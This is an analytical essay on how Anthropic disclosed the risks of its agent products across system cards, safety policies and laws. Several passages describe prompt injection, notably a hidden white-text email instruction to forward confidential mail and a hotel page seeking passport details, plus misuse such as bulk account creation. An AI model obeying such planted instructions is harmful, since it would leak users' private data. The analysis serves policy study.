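# How Anthropic documented the risks of computer use, Claude Code and Claude for Chrome

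## The three products and the documents that describe their risks

Anthropic is an American AI company that develops Claude, a family of large language models. These programs are trained on very large amounts of text and produce text in reply to text and images. Between October 2024 and August 2025, Anthropic released three products that let Claude take actions as well as write. Software like this is usually called an agent. Computer use lets Claude operate a computer using screenshots, Claude Code lets it edit and run software from a programmer's terminal, and Claude for Chrome lets it click and type in a person's web browser.

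With each major model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on the model's capabilities, its safety tests and the decision to release it. Anthropic published no system card for computer use, Claude Code or Claude for Chrome, but it described many of their risks in launch announcements, help pages, developer documentation and the system cards of the models that run inside them. The lack of product cards is therefore not enough to judge Anthropic's disclosure, which also depends on what it disclosed, where a reader could find it, and whether it met the standard Anthropic had set for itself.

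### What each product does

Computer use, the first of the three products, was released to developers as a public beta. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), called it "experimental—at times cumbersome and error-prone". A developer gives Claude a task and access to a machine. Claude receives a screenshot, works out how many pixels the cursor has to travel, issues a click or a keystroke, and receives another screenshot. *Developing a computer use model*, a companion post from the same day, compared this view of the screen to a flipbook, since Claude can miss anything that happens between screenshots.

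Claude Code followed four months later. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* introduced it as a limited research preview, an early release that the developer labels experimental. It works in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. It can read code, change files, write and run tests, and send the finished work to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Anthropic described it as "keeping you in the loop at every step". By the general release in May 2025, Anthropic had connected Claude Code to two popular code editors and let it run tasks in the background, so some of its work no longer happened in front of the user.

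The browser agent is an extension for Google Chrome. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced its release to 1,000 subscribers on Max, one of Anthropic's costlier plans, for jobs such as managing calendars, drafting email replies and filing expense reports. Anthropic later renamed it Claude in Chrome. *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the 2026 post on its general release, explains that the extension acts through the user's "existing logins", so Claude can reach internal dashboards and supplier portals it has no other connection to. That release also let Claude act without the user approving each step, with a classifier (a smaller program trained to sort inputs or actions into safe and unsafe) checking every action first. In August 2026, Anthropic began to merge the extension's side panel into Cowork, its agent for everyday office work, and announced the change in *The Claude in Chrome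 side panel is now Claude Cowork*.

| Date | Product | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Computer use | Public beta for developers, with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude Code | Limited research preview, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Code | General release, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| 26 August 2025 | Claude for Chrome | Pilot with 1,000 Max subscribers |
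| 16 September 2025 | Claude for Chrome | Expansion to 10,000 Max subscribers |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude for Chrome | Beta for all Max subscribers |
| 18 December 2025 | Claude for Chrome | Beta for all paid plans |
| 2026 | Claude in Chrome | General release on all paid plans |

The 2025 dates for Claude for Chrome come from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*. For Claude Code, the news site TestingCatalog reproduced Anthropic's 24 February announcement, and the independent AI researcher Simon Willison, in *Live blog* (2025), reported the May launch from the event.

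### A model and a product built on it

A language model can act on a computer only through other software. According to Anthropic's documentation for computer use, Claude produces a structured request, such as a click at certain coordinates, and the developer's program carries it out and returns the result. This cycle repeats without further input from the user until Claude makes no more requests. The product includes everything around the model, such as the tools, the accounts Claude can access, the standing instructions, the filters, and the points at which the software stops to ask the user for permission.

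The product and the model it runs change on separate schedules. Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4.5 the default model in the Chrome extension on 29 September 2025 and replaced it with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 15 October. On 24 November, Anthropic added a mode in which the user approves a plan once and Claude carries it out without asking again. This mode changed how much a person oversees, whichever model was running, and testing the model alone would not reveal this change.

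This is why the same model can carry different risks depending on where it is used. If a document misleads Claude in a plain chat window, the result is a bad paragraph, which the user can read and ignore. In a terminal, the result may be a deleted file or a harmful command. In a logged-in browser, it may be a purchase or an email sent in the user's name. In a November 2025 post on browser security, Anthropic said that browsing increases the risk because any page, advertisement or script may carry an attack, and because a browser offers many actions for an attacker to exploit.

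Measured attack success also varied by setting. Anthropic (2026) reported results from a benchmark that gave attackers up to 15 attempts against Claude Haiku 5.5. They succeeded 0.2% of the time in coding, 4.0% in tool use and 24.4% when the model operated a computer through its screen. A single figure for the model would have hidden this gap, though part of it may come from the tests, because the scenarios differ between settings.

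### Prompt injection and misuse

Prompt injection is the risk that comes up most often in these documents. It means planting instructions in material that an agent will read, so that the agent acts against its user's wishes. Willison coined the term in 2022, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic's November 2025 post gives an example in which a user asks Claude to go through recent emails and draft replies to any meeting requests. One email, which looks like a vendor inquiry, contains an instruction to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address. The instruction is in white text on a white background, so Claude reads it without the user seeing it. If Claude complies, it forwards the private emails before the user receives the drafts.

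The attack works because the model receives both the user's request and the vendor's email as input, and it can't be certain from the words alone who wrote them. Developers train models to treat the two differently, but the training doesn't always work.

In misuse, unlike prompt injection, the user is the one with bad intentions, for instance someone who tells Claude to open fake accounts or spread malware. A confirmation box such as "Do you want to send this?" can protect the victim of a prompt injection, who never asked for the email to go out, but it won't stop a user who wants the harm and will click yes. Against misuse, a developer has to rely on the model's refusals, on monitoring and on closing accounts.

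Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, from February 2025, treats malicious use and prompt injection under separate headings. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, the technical document that accompanied computer use in October 2024, distinguished them less clearly. It defined prompt injection as an attack in which "a malicious user feeds instructions to a model", which describes misuse about as well. Yet the precautions it recommended in the same passage, such as running Claude on a separate virtual machine and restricting internet access, make most sense against hostile content from outside. The companion blog post, published the same day, distinguished the two risks more clearly than the addendum did.

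An agent can also do harm by accident, without an attacker. While Anthropic was recording demonstrations for the computer use launch, Claude clicked the wrong thing, stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage.

### How Anthropic counts attacks

Anthropic reports resistance to prompt injection in two forms. The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that work:

attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ attacks counted

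A prevention score is 100% minus the attack success rate, so the 88% prevention score in the 3.7 Sonnet card means an attack success rate of 12%. Comparing figures between documents is harder than converting them, for three reasons.

- **Which attacks count.** In November 2025 Anthropic divided by the attacks that the model encountered. If testers plant 1,000 attacks, and an agent comes across 400 of them and obeys 20, the rate is 2% of those planted and 5% of those encountered.
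- **How many tries the attacker gets.** If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%. Real attempts are not independent, since a capable attacker learns from failure, but the direction holds.
- **What is under test.** A rate may describe the model alone or the model together with the product's safeguards. Only a test of the combination describes what a customer uses.

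### The kinds of document

System cards are the longest and most formal of the documents. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet card runs to a little over 40 pages. Willison (2025) reported that its successor for Claude 4 had 120 pages, and he could find only a direct link to the file, with no web page introducing it. System cards suit readers who can follow an evaluation, and Anthropic recommended the 3.7 Sonnet card to "other AI labs and researchers". The Claude 4 card gives its month of issue and has a public changelog. On 2 September, Anthropic (2025) recorded there that it had corrected wrong numbers for a Claude Code test, and that the right ones had already appeared on 5 August in another model's card.

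An addendum extends an existing card to a new or upgraded model. Before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic called the cards "model cards". The October 2024 addendum is 14 pages long, including references, and covers two models. Computer use is one of its many subjects. Its first page has no date; the date is in a note on the front of the parent document, Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), for Claude Opus 4.1, came out three weeks before the Chrome pilot. Its section on agents has headings for computer use and agentic coding, but not for a browser extension.

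Launch posts are much shorter, and Anthropic writes them for customers. They usually carry an exact date, but their text can change later. The computer use post now opens with a price change for Claude 3.5 Haiku dated 3 December 2024. Anthropic flagged that edit, but readers can't tell from the page whether it made others without flagging them. The posts are partly advertising, though it would be unfair to dismiss them as only that. On the day of the Chrome pilot, Willison (2025) gave Anthropic credit for devoting most of its post and the accompanying support article to security risks, even though he strongly expected that nobody could build such an extension safely.

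The help pages are for ordinary users, and their dates are the hardest to establish. The extension's release notes are marked "Updated yesterday" and use the name Claude in Chrome even in the entry for August 2025, when the product was still called Claude for Chrome. Anthropic sent pilot users to a safety guide in its Help Center. The guide's original and new addresses now lead to the same text, in which Anthropic names prompt injection as the biggest risk for browser agents and discusses Cowork, a later product. Only an archived copy would show what pilot users read in 2025.

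Anthropic writes its developer documentation for a narrower audience, the programmers who build on Claude, and also rewrites it in place. In September 2025 its page on computer use described classifiers that run "on your prompts". By 2026, Anthropic's *Computer use tool* described classifiers that scan "what the tools return, such as screenshots". In this documentation, Anthropic also asks developers to tell their own users about the risks and get their consent before switching computer use on. A person using another company's product may therefore depend on that company for any warning.

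In October 2025, Anthropic's documentation site listed six cards, each for a model or a family of models. Its Transparency Hub, a website of shorter summaries, is also organized by model. Yet in the Claude 3 model card, months before any of the three products launched, Anthropic had written that it documents the limitations and potential risks of "our products". The model documents do include some information about the products. For example, the 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports how the model handled malicious requests in Claude Code. A card organized around a model can show how often that model resists an attack. But the harm a successful attack does to the user depends on permissions, logins and default settings, which the card covers only if Anthropic chooses to add them.

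## What Anthropic said a model release should be documented with

Anthropic has written a good deal about what AI developers should publish, and nearly all of it concerns models. These texts include promises about its own conduct and proposals for laws that would bind every large developer. A California statute has also been in force since January 2026. Of the main texts, only a set of commitments to the White House and the second version of Anthropic's own safety policy existed when Anthropic released computer use in October 2024.

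### The White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation on much the same issues came into force.

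In the sixth commitment, the companies promised to publish reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should cover the company's safety evaluations, the limitations that affect how people should use the model, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The stated aim was for users to understand the AI systems "they use or interact with". That aim applies to products as much as to models, but the companies promised reports only for model releases.

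It is less clear which models the commitments cover. They apply to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the examples of that frontier include GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, the Claude models behind all three products are covered. If it means the time of each release, a company owes a report only when its new model is more powerful than everything already on the market, which would exempt many releases. The 2023 examples favor the first reading, but the text doesn't settle the question.

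As part of red-teaming, the companies agreed to give significant attention to "the effects of system interaction and tool use" when they test major new models, and to disclose their red-teaming procedures in their public reports. So a company releasing a new model that can operate a computer should test that ability and write about it. Under this text, a company that later gives an old model a new tool has no further obligation.

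### The Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) took effect on 15 October 2024, a week before the computer use launch. The RSP is Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It set thresholds for two model capabilities: significantly helping people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and automating or greatly speeding up AI research. It listed cyberattacks as a risk to watch but set no threshold for them. An email that tricks Claude into forwarding someone's private messages would do far less harm than the dangers the RSP covers. For lesser harms, Anthropic pointed readers to its Usage Policy, the rules customers agree to.

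The RSP has two passages on publication. The more concrete one is in an appendix that describes the ASL-2 (AI Safety Level 2) Standard, the level of protection that applied to all of Anthropic's models at the time. The first item listed is publishing model cards for "significant new models" that describe their capabilities, limitations, evaluations and intended uses. This item is the closest thing to a rule on system cards that was in force at any of the three launches, though Anthropic didn't define "significant".

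In the other passage, from the section on transparency, Anthropic committed to release "key information related to the evaluation and deployment of our models", leaving out sensitive details. When it deployed a model, it would publish summaries of any related Capability Report and Safeguards Report. In a Capability Report, which is internal, Anthropic uses test results to argue that a model is far enough below the dangerous thresholds. In a Safeguards Report, it makes the same kind of case for the stronger protections a more dangerous model would need.

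Whether there was a Capability Report to summarize depended on a test that comes earlier in the policy. Anthropic first makes a preliminary assessment, which asks whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. It counts as such in either of two cases:

1. The model does notably better on automated tests in risky domains, by at least four times in what Anthropic calls Effective Compute. The measure combines computing power with better algorithms. Roughly speaking, a model trained with twice the computing power and methods twice as efficient would reach the mark.
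2. Six months' worth of "finetuning and other capability elicitation methods" have accumulated. Finetuning is further training of a finished model, and elicitation means getting the most out of what it can already do.

In a footnote, Anthropic described the second category as broad and gave improved prompting and agent scaffolding as examples. Scaffolding is the software that lets a model work through a task in steps and use tools. Anthropic measured the six months in calendar time because it could not measure how much such improvements add. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order a full assessment at any time. Otherwise, Anthropic said, "no further testing is necessary".

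The policy therefore treated tools as a source of new capability, but a new tool might not be assessed until months after its release. If Anthropic fully assessed a model in January and gave it control of a web browser in April, the browser wouldn't trigger an assessment. The next assessment would be due in July, after six months, and would cover the browser along with everything else that had changed. The first version of the policy set the interval at three months. Anthropic lengthened it in the revision that took effect a week before computer use was released, explaining that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test frequently at the expense of testing thoroughly.

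A full assessment has four parts. Anthropic maps the ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, tests for the abilities involved, tries to draw out the model's best performance, and forecasts how much better the model may do before the next assessment. For the third part, Anthropic assumes that an attacker might bypass the model's safety training or steal the model, so it tests versions without that training. It also considers what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding, finetuning and expert prompting. At a minimum, it finetunes the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. The findings go into the Capability Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on deployment.

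A sensible argument for this design is that if Anthropic has already tested a model with tools and without its usual refusals, a product that gives the public some of those tools shouldn't reveal any catastrophic ability that the tests missed. The argument works reasonably well for weapons, where the worry is what the model can do for a determined user. It also applies in part to Claude Code, because one of the policy's checkpoints was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. It doesn't work for prompt injection, because a browser agent exposes Claude to hostile web pages while it has the user's logins, and testing how much Claude could help a weapons maker does little to show how often such a page would fool it.

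Anthropic amended the policy twice in 2025. According to the changelog in later versions, the March amendment concerned capability thresholds and the May amendment concerned security against theft by insiders. Neither entry mentions publication, so the October 2024 publication terms appear to have still applied during both Claude Code releases and the Chrome pilot.

### What the cards habitually contained

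Anthropic published more than these texts required. Its 2025 cards explained how it had set up its tests and gave the results, often as percentages. They also stated the AI Safety Level at which Anthropic was releasing the model and why, and usually named outside organizations that had examined the model before release. Neither the White House text nor the RSP required Anthropic to describe, for example, how many prompt injection attacks it had tried on a model or how often they succeeded with safeguards switched off.

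Anthropic said in the 28 August 2025 edition of its Transparency Hub, dated two days after the Chrome pilot began, that it publishes detailed documentation "with each new model family release", in the form of a card or an addendum. The documentation covers benchmark performance, known limitations and potential risks, the results of safety evaluations and red-teaming, and training information. Anthropic also names three outside evaluators in the hub: the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which are government bodies, and METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. When Anthropic updated the hub in July 2026, it kept the sentence about model families word for word.

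A company's usual practice is a weaker standard than a promise, but Anthropic has used its own practices as an argument. In a December 2025 post about California's new law, it praised legislators for turning practices that responsible labs "already voluntarily follow" into legal duties, so that no lab could quietly drop them later. Anthropic therefore has little reason to object if readers compare its product launches with what it usually publishes. However, its usual practice was always about documenting models, and the Claude 3 model card's remark about documenting the risks of "our products" is almost the only one of its kind.

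### The proposals and principles of summer 2025

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) came out on 7 July, after computer use and both Claude Code releases but seven weeks before the Chrome pilot. It proposed state, federal or international legislation that would apply only to the largest developers. Its example thresholds were annual revenue of about $100 million, or annual research or capital spending of about $1 billion.

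The proposal defines a system card as a summary of the developer's testing and evaluation procedures, the results, and the mitigations required. The developer should publish it at deployment and update it "if the model is substantially revised".

Anthropic left "substantially revised" undefined. Retraining a model so that it behaves differently would surely count. Connecting the same model to a browser probably wouldn't, because only the software around the model changes. Training a model further so that it can use a new tool well could count, depending on how much training "substantially" implies.

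The proposal again covered only catastrophic risks. Developers would have to publish a framework for handling chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms and "misaligned model autonomy", meaning harm from a model acting on aims its developer didn't intend. Users of an agent would learn about prompt injection from such a card only if the developer chose to include it.

A month later Anthropic published *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, which sets out five principles that Anthropic said it aims to follow. Agents should keep people in control, show what they are doing, act in line with human values, protect privacy and resist attack. The page has no date, but a follow-up post from April 2026 dates the framework to "last August". The page also says Anthropic introduced Claude Code "last year", which fits 2026 better than 2025, so either that was a slip or Anthropic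 edited the text later.

One of the framework's principles is transparency, by which Anthropic meant that users should be able to see why an agent does what it does. Its example is an agent that is asked to reduce customer churn and starts writing to the facilities team about office layouts. The user should be able to see that the agent did this because it found that customers of salespeople in the noisy open-plan area leave more often. Anthropic said that a running to-do list serves this purpose in Claude Code. The framework describes design choices such as that list and the default that Claude Code may read files freely but must ask before changing them. It was the only text from this period that dealt directly with products, and it contains no commitment to publish test results or to document an agent before release.

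### California's law

The first of these texts with legal force is California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the National Law Review, it covers developers of very large models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places heavier duties on developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year.

The law requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) says the duty arises when the developer makes the model available to a third party. On that reading, a small pilot with outside customers would require a report if the model was new.

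The report includes some basic information. ZwillGen, another law firm, lists a website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output and intended uses. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* adds the results of risk assessments, third-party evaluations and mitigation measures. A company that already publishes long system cards would have little trouble meeting these requirements.

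Developers also have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025 in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control over them. Anthropic uses it to comply with SB 53 and other regulation, and keeps the RSP as a separate, voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice is, even where that goes further than the law.

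In the same post, Anthropic said it releases "detailed system cards when we launch new models". It also restated the main points of its July proposal, but reworded the one on system cards to say that developers should update a card if they have "substantially modified" a model, the phrase used in the Californian statute. Neither the statute nor the proposal clearly requires a developer to publish anything when it builds a new product on an unchanged model.

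This applies to models that Anthropic released in 2026, including those that ran Claude in Chrome by its general release, but none of it applied to the launches of 2024 and 2025.

### Risk Reports

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic has released to the public, along with any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. It describes how Anthropic thinks its models could contribute to a catastrophe, the evidence on what they can do, the protections in place and how well those protections work. It then gives an overall judgment of the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it.

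Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule. It said that, "unlike system cards", it would not publish one with each new model. If it released a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it would publish a discussion of what had changed, in the system card or elsewhere.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund analyzed the new policy for GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy. They thought Risk Reports went further than system cards because the reports include an assessment of overall risk and the reasoning behind the decision to proceed. They also warned that the system still relies mostly on self-reporting. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and the policy requires independent review only in narrow circumstances.

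Several revisions followed within five months, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Since a change in May, Anthropic has had to analyze a newly released model separately only if the model is significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analyzed in public. A system card counts as such an analysis. The July revision lets a Risk Report describe the situation on a fixed date up to 30 days before publication.

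Under the 2026 policy, when a Risk Report describes a protection, Anthropic has to keep its practice in line with that description or report noteworthy changes, generally in the next Risk Report. This could reveal a change to a product's filters, but only if the filters guard against a catastrophic risk. In the 2026 versions, Anthropic mentions system cards as something it already publishes, but it no longer calls for model cards for significant new models, as it did in 2024. That requirement was in the detailed lists of required controls, which Anthropic had dropped. The omission probably had little practical effect, because by then the law (SB 53) required something similar.

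### Models, capabilities and the wording of June 2026

*Trustworthy agents*, Anthropic's April 2026 follow-up to its agent principles, divides an agent into four parts: the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails it works under), the tools, and the environment it runs in. It says an agent's behavior depends on all four, although most discussion of AI policy centers on the model.

The post also pointed out that agents are hard to document well because there is no rigorous, standard way to compare how well they resist prompt injection. Companies test their own systems with their own methods, and nobody independently verifies the results. A card for a browser agent would therefore contain figures that readers couldn't easily compare with another company's.

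Two months later, in its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed new rules, written mainly for the US federal government. They would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic said these developers should publish a system card for each covered model they release and when they "add a major new capability".

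The words about new capabilities matter for products like these because, under a rule that covers only new models, the release schedule can determine whether the public gets an account of the risks. If a company releases a new model that can operate a web browser, any rule triggered by a new model requires it to publish a system card. If the company instead releases the model and its card first and adds the browser agent six months later, the agent's users face the same risks, but a rule about new models doesn't require another document, though a rule about new capabilities might.

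Anthropic released computer use with an upgraded model, and both Claude Code releases came on the same day as new models. The Claude for Chrome pilot did not come with a new model.

| Text | Force | What calls for a new document | A new feature on an unchanged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Voluntary promise | Public release of a significant new model beyond the frontier | Not covered |
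| RSP 2.0, October 2024 | Voluntary promise | A card for a significant new model; report summaries when a model is deployed | Counts toward the six months that lead to a full assessment |
| Transparency proposal, July 2025 | Proposal for law | Deployment or substantial revision of a model | Probably not covered |
| Agent principles, August 2025 | Stated aim | Nothing | Covered by design principles, with no document required |
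| SB 53, January 2026 | Law | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Probably not covered |
| RSP 3.0 to 3.4, 2026 | Voluntary promise | Every three to six months; also a significantly more capable model | At most, an entry in the next Risk Report |
| Advanced AI Framework, June 2026 (introduction) | Proposal for law | A covered model or "a major new capability" | Covered, if the capability is major and new |
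| Advanced AI Framework, June 2026 (detailed provision) | Proposal for law | General release of a model that is materially more capable, or has materially weaker safeguards, in one of four risk categories | Probably not covered |

There are still decent reasons to base the rule on models. A new model release is easy to identify, while features are harder to count and change constantly. Anthropic changed the Chrome extension's default model or its permissions several times in the autumn of 2025 alone. If every such change required a system card, writing the cards would either delay product changes or become a formality. The most dangerous abilities also come mainly from the model, so a regulator worried about weapons has good reason to examine models first.

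People would also argue over what counts as major or new under a rule about capabilities. In August 2025, Anthropic could have argued that Claude for Chrome added no capability, because Claude had been able to operate a whole computer, including its browser, since October 2024. A critic could reply that the extension, unlike computer use on a separate machine, gave Claude access to the accounts the user was logged in to. The critic's case is stronger on risk, but "capability" is an awkward word for a change that was mostly in Claude's access.

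The framework's detailed provision is narrower than its introduction. There, Anthropic recommended a system card when a developer deploys a covered model "for general access" and the model either is materially more capable than any covered model the developer has deployed before or has materially weaker safeguards than an earlier covered model of similar or greater ability. Both conditions apply only to four categories of risk: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The words "major new capability" appear in neither the provision nor Anthropic's shorter summary of the proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which mentions only system cards for "frontier models" and notes that California and New York already require them.

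The phrase is therefore weak evidence of a settled position. Anthropic described the purpose of a system card in terms that include new features, but it did so ten months after the Chrome pilot and in a non-binding proposal. Under the provision it actually recommended to legislators, a pilot for 1,000 subscribers wouldn't count as general access. Even a full release that let Claude act in the browser without asking first would probably fall outside the provision, because asking for confirmation protects a user's email and bank account, and harm to those is not among the four risks.

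## Computer use in October 2024: a launch post and a model card addendum

Anthropic released computer use on 22 October 2024 as a new ability of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company described the risks in an announcement, a research post, the addendum to the Claude 3 model card and a set of warnings for developers. These texts don't all cover the same risks. The addendum is the most formal of them, but at least one of the others is more candid.

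### How it worked, and how well

Anthropic published a demo to help developers set up a machine for Claude to operate. It runs a Linux desktop inside a container, which separates the desktop from the rest of the developer's computer. In *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, Willison (2024) described getting Claude to search his website, compile small programs and install software on launch day, but found it terrible at Sudoku.

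Claude could now give the exact point on a screenshot where a click should land, which earlier Claude models couldn't do reliably. Anthropic trained it to count pixels accurately and to operate a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor. For safety, Anthropic kept Claude off the internet during this training. Anthropic's researchers were surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software. Claude still couldn't drag or zoom, and in one demonstration it left a coding task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

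Anthropic measured Claude's computer use with OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic tasks in desktop and web applications. A script checks the result of each task. Claude worked from screenshots alone, although OSWorld can also supply a text description of the screen. It completed 14.9% of the tasks within the standard limit of 15 steps. When Anthropic raised the limit to 50 steps and improved the prompt, Claude completed 22%, compared with 72.36% for people.

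| Type of task | Claude, 15 steps | Claude, 50 steps | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 54.2% | 41.7% | 75.00% |
| Office | 7.7% | 17.9% | 71.79% |
| Daily | 16.7% | 24.4% | 70.51% |
| Professional | 24.5% | 40.8% | 73.47% |
| Workflow across several applications | 7.9% | 10.9% | 73.27% |
| Overall | 14.9% | 22% | 72.36% |

Anthropic changed the prompt as well as the step limit, so the extra steps may not explain all of the gain. The drop on operating system tasks is probably noise, because the error margins fit a group of about 24 tasks, so the drop amounts to three tasks. With 50 steps, Claude did worst on jobs that span several applications, which are the closest to what an office worker would want to hand over.

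The next-best system scored 7.7% according to Anthropic's research post and 7.8% according to its announcement. Claude scored about twice as high but still failed most of the time. These figures mattered in 2024 because Anthropic's safety case rested partly on Claude's limited ability to use computers. They are now out of date, and *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* calls Anthropic's newer models "a significant step forward".

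### What Anthropic disclosed, and where

In the announcement, Anthropic advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks. It warned that computer use might offer a new way to commit fraud or spread spam and misinformation, and said it had built classifiers to detect when someone was using the feature and whether harm was occurring. The announcement didn't mention prompt injection, in which content on a web page, for example, could turn Claude against its user.

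Anthropic gave its plainest warning in the developer documentation and the instructions for the demonstration version. Willison described a big red "Caution" box in both. Anthropic told developers there that Claude would sometimes obey commands it found in web pages or images, even when they conflicted with the user's instructions. In the addendum, Anthropic wrote that it had made the model better at recognizing and resisting prompt injection. Both statements can be true, but a developer who read only the second would not learn from it that the problem remained.

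Anthropic's advice was much the same in both places. Besides a virtual machine (a simulated computer isolated from the real one) and restricted internet access, the addendum recommends limiting access to sensitive data and keeping a human involved in sensitive tasks. The advice is sensible, and Anthropic was still giving it in 2026, but it makes the product less useful, because an assistant without the user's logins can't do much with the user's accounts. Anthropic's 2025 documentation advised developers to keep login details away from Claude, then explained how to supply a username and password if Claude needed them, and warned that doing so raised the risk from prompt injection.

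The addendum gives no success rate for prompt injection attacks. Anthropic wrote that it had built internal test sets of these attacks and trained on adversarial interactions, so it could have measured one. It reported only that both new models were "better able" to recognize such prompts, without saying by how much. The addendum does give results for mathematics, coding and chart reading, many of them to a tenth of a percentage point. Perhaps the early test sets were too small or too artificial for a published rate to mean much. Even so, a rough figure with that caveat would have helped a developer decide whether to connect Claude to a mailbox. Anthropic published a rate four months later, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

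### A malicious user or a malicious page

In the addendum, Anthropic defined prompt injection as an attack by a malicious user, and Willison (2024) reproduced the passage on his blog the next day. In the research post, Anthropic wrote that Claude might be exposed to injected instructions because it reads screenshots from computers connected to the internet. In that case, the attacker is whoever wrote the content on the screen.

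Teaching a model to distrust its user doesn't necessarily teach it to distrust what it reads on that user's behalf. Suppose a travel company builds a booking assistant on Claude and instructs it to discuss only travel. A customer who types "ignore your instructions" is attacking the company, and Claude should side with the company. Now suppose an honest customer asks for a hotel, and one hotel's page contains a hidden instruction to send the customer's passport details to a stranger. In this case the customer is the victim, and Claude should side with the customer by not following the instruction.

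This affects how to interpret the improvement Anthropic reported. Anthropic wrote that the models were better at recognizing adversarial prompts "from a user" and at behaving in line with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. If its test sets followed the same definition, we can infer little from the improvement about how the models handle hostile web pages. The addendum doesn't describe the attacks, so we can't tell whether they did.

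The definition also affects what precautions a developer would take. A company that expects attacks from users might think it enough to give the tool only to trusted employees, but those employees would still be exposed to attacks from any page Claude opened for them.

The wording probably carried over from chatbots, where the user types nearly everything the model reads. But it appeared in the document that readers were most likely to use as a technical reference.

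### Four kinds of misuse

Anthropic's Trust & Safety staff also red-teamed computer use for abuse by its own users. In the addendum, Anthropic named four risks:

- scaled account creation, or opening accounts in bulk
- scaled content distribution, or posting material in bulk
- age assurance bypass, or getting past checks on a user's age
- abusive form filling, which Anthropic didn't explain but which could include flooding an organization with false submissions

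Anthropic wrote that "none were deemed imminent". It didn't say what it meant by "imminent", how its testers had tried these abuses or how often Claude had complied.

The reason was probably Claude's unreliability, which Anthropic mentioned in the next paragraph. That offers little reassurance about bulk abuse, because a spammer can tolerate a high failure rate. If a tool works 15% of the time, 10,000 attempts to open an account still produce 1,500 accounts. OSWorld didn't measure account creation, and Claude was slow enough in 2024 to make such a campaign costly, but a low success rate alone wouldn't have prevented it.

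With the US presidential election two weeks away, Anthropic said in the research post that it was monitoring election-related requests. It had also built systems to steer Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and interacting with government websites. These measures address at least two of the four risks. By 2025, Anthropic was telling developers in its documentation that it was limiting Claude's ability to create accounts and share content on social platforms.

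The addendum includes figures for misuse in ordinary chat. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the upgraded model refused 89.2% of toxic requests, down from 96.4% for its predecessor. It also wrongly refused fewer harmless requests, 5.3% compared with 11.0%. The same release let Claude operate a computer, but Anthropic published no matching figures for requests made through computer use.

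### What the outside testers examined

In the addendum, Anthropic reported that the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, as they were then called, had tested the model before release, and that METR had assessed it independently. The addendum included none of their findings. Four weeks later, the two institutes published a summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and a long technical report.

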